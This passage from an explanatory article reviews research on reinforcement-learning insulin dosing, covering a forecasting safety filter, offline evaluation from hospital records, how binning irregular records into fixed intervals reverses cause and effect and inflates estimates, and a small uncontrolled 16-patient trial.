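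If the forecast drops below 80 at any point, or rises above an upper threshold somewhat below 180, the filter makes that choice less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, suppose the agent would choose 4 units with 70% probability and 1 unit with 30% probability. If the filter lowers the log-probability of the dangerous 4-unit dose by 3, the weight of that dose drops from 0.7 to 0.7 × e^(−3), or about 0.035. Its new probability is 0.035/0.335, or about 10%.

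The threshold of 80 mg/dL leaves a margin of 10 above 70, where low blood sugar begins. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast has a 95% chance of being no more than 10 too high, a dose that passes has at least a 95% chance of keeping the patient at 70 or above. The proof works for any percentage, but it covers only one decision at a time. If ten decisions each carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one low would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

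In tests, the forecast was off by 2.8 mg/dL on average, well inside the margin. But the network had learned from the same simulator that supplied the test patients. If the simulator's equations leave out something that affects real patients, such as a fever, neither the forecast nor the test will account for it. Real sensors also add errors, often around 10 mg/dL at a reading of 100.

It is strange to stop forecasting between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where a patient has the least room for a mistake. Kwon and colleagues switched the forecast off there because small errors made the filter overcorrect near the boundary, for instance by repeatedly recommending carbohydrate. A patient at 78 mg/dL could therefore get a dose that the filter would discourage at 82. The agent may have learned not to give insulin at 78, and the simulated patient has some safety checks too, but the forecast offers no protection.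 A fixed rule against insulin below 80 except with a meal would cover much of this gap, and forecasting errors could not trigger it.

### What the filter gained

The table shows how many percentage points the filter added to time in range on the new patients:

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
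| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |
| Average | +4.50 | +7.78 | +4.38 |

Kwon and colleagues highlight their best results, gains of 13 to 14 points from two algorithms on type 2 patients with a pump. With the filter, those two algorithms kept patients in range 95% and 93% of the time. For type 1 diabetes, the paper gives an average gain of 6.08 points, but that is roughly correct only if the average covers just the six algorithms that improved.

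For type 2 patients without a pump, the filter made blood sugar swing more widely with three of the algorithms, even though time in range rose slightly. Wide swings raise the risk of complications and low blood sugar.

A simpler filter with fixed rules often gave worse results than no filter. It corrected high blood sugar with a large dose of insulin, which pushed blood sugar too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it too high again. But with the weakest agents, CUP and PCPO, the simpler filter sometimes did better than the forecasting filter. The forecasting filter can only choose among the options an agent proposes, so it can't do much when all of them are bad.

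Forecasts also fail when something unexpected happens. Kwon and colleagues give unreported meals and sudden stress as examples. TSODE also checks doses against a forecast, but Liu and colleagues let it skip the forecast when blood sugar is high and rising. It then relies on fixed limits, such as a cap on how much insulin can be active at once.

### Estimating results from past records

A simulator contains only what its designers put into it. Hospital records describe real patients, but they show only what happened after the treatment that doctors chose. To evaluate an untried algorithm from records, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen the treatment instead.

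In a simple case, the records might contain 100 patients with a blood sugar of 250. Doctors gave 2 units of insulin to 80 of them, 40 of whom reached the healthy range, and 4 units to the other 20, 15 of whom reached it. An algorithm that always gives 4 units would have an estimated success rate of 75%, compared with 55% for the doctors. The estimate is fair only if the two groups were alike. If doctors gave the larger dose to patients who were about to eat, that dose could be dangerous for the others.

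Treatment also involves a series of decisions, and each one changes the patient's condition before the next. A common method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a network to estimate the value of each decision:

value = reward until the next decision + estimated value of the algorithm's next decision

The reward comes from the records, and the network computes the last term itself. Training repeats this calculation many times. After training, the estimated value of the algorithm's first decision serves as the estimate for the whole course of treatment.

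Most research on learned treatment goes no further than simulators or past records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained algorithms on health records. Only three tested the algorithm prospectively in people, and two used a simulator. The other 45 relied entirely on past records.

### How grouping records reverses cause and effect

Staff measure blood sugar and change doses at irregular times, but most training methods are designed for decisions at regular intervals. Of the 50 studies, 43 therefore used data converted to fixed intervals, usually by averaging the data within each interval. Only one of the other seven explicitly modelled the irregular timing.

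This conversion can make a treatment look like the cause of the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose a patient's blood sugar averages 140 from 9:00 to 10:00. A nurse gets a reading of 250 at 10:10 and raises the insulin rate at 10:24. With one-hour intervals, the reading and the response both fall between 10:00 and 11:00. The usual procedure pairs each action with readings from the previous interval, so in the algorithm's data, the nurse raises the insulin at 140 and blood sugar then rises to 250.

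The procedure doesn't pair the action with readings from the same interval because some of those readings would come from after the dose change, and the algorithm would learn from information that the nurse didn't have. With fixed intervals, however, preventing this error causes the other one.

Frost and colleagues measured how often the reversal happens in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They found about 41,000 pairs in which a high reading was followed by an increase in insulin, or a low reading by a decrease or a stop. Even with one-hour intervals, more than 70% of these pairs fell within a single interval and were therefore reversed, and the share was higher with longer intervals.

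That figure is about what we would expect from the delay between a high reading and the response, which was typically 14 minutes. If the reading can come at any point in the hour, the response falls in the same hour about 77% of the time (46/60). With four-hour intervals, the same calculation gives 94%.

Averaging also hides dangerous readings. A reading of 50 and one of 190 average to 120, which looks healthy. When staff changed the insulin rate several times in one interval, the converted record shows a single change that staff never made.

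### Estimates that hid the damage

Frost and colleagues then used the UVA/Padova simulator to find out whether these distortions affect treatment. A moderately skilled agent, standing in for the clinician, made treatment decisions for virtual patients at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. This produced 10 million steps of records. The team prepared several versions of these records and trained three algorithms on each, with 50 training runs per combination. They then tested the results on six new virtual patients, also treated at irregular intervals.

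| Version of the records | How the trained algorithms did | Estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Two of the three clearly beat the stand-in clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Converted to a decision every 10 minutes | One modestly beat the stand-in | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour intervals | None beat the stand-in | Much too high |
| Four-hour intervals | All did worse than the stand-in | Much too high |

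Algorithms trained on four-hour intervals, which are common in research on sepsis, did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing. One of the three methods imitates the decisions in the records. When it was trained on grouped records, nearly every run ended early because the virtual patient's blood sugar fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL, either of which would probably kill a real person.

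The estimates did not show this. For algorithms trained on grouped records, the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the algorithms achieved. The evaluation used records with the same distortions as the training data, so a dose that the algorithm rated highly for the wrong reason also scored well in the evaluation. The same problem arises when a checker relies on the same faulty drug table as the model it checks.

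Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and using a training method that accounts for how long each decision lasts. In their experiment, this gave the best algorithms and trustworthy estimates. A hospital could also ask anyone who presents an estimate from past records whether they grouped the data first.

The effect may be larger or smaller in real hospitals. The simulation set the time between decisions at random, regardless of the patient's condition, whereas nurses check unstable patients more often. The agents also saw only a few measurements, so losing detail may have hurt them more than it would hurt an algorithm with a full record. The reversed pairs, however, came from real patients.

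### A trial in 16 patients

Only one of the three human trials in that review tested insulin. The others tested brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. In the insulin trial, *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained an algorithm on hospital records to adjust insulin doses, then used it to treat 16 people with type 2 diabetes, without a comparison group.

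The patients' average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), an improvement that met the target the researchers had set in advance. No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

This trial is better evidence than any estimate from records, because real patients received the algorithm's doses. Real patients leave meals unfinished, catch infections and get their insulin late, which a simulator may not include. But blood sugar often improves in hospital anyway, when staff control meals and check readings several times a day. Without a comparison group, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. A larger trial could measure that by randomly assigning patients to the algorithm or to a doctor's usual dosing.

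Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. With no severe lows among them, the true rate could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper limit). A trial would need about 300 patients with no severe lows to bring that limit down to 1%.
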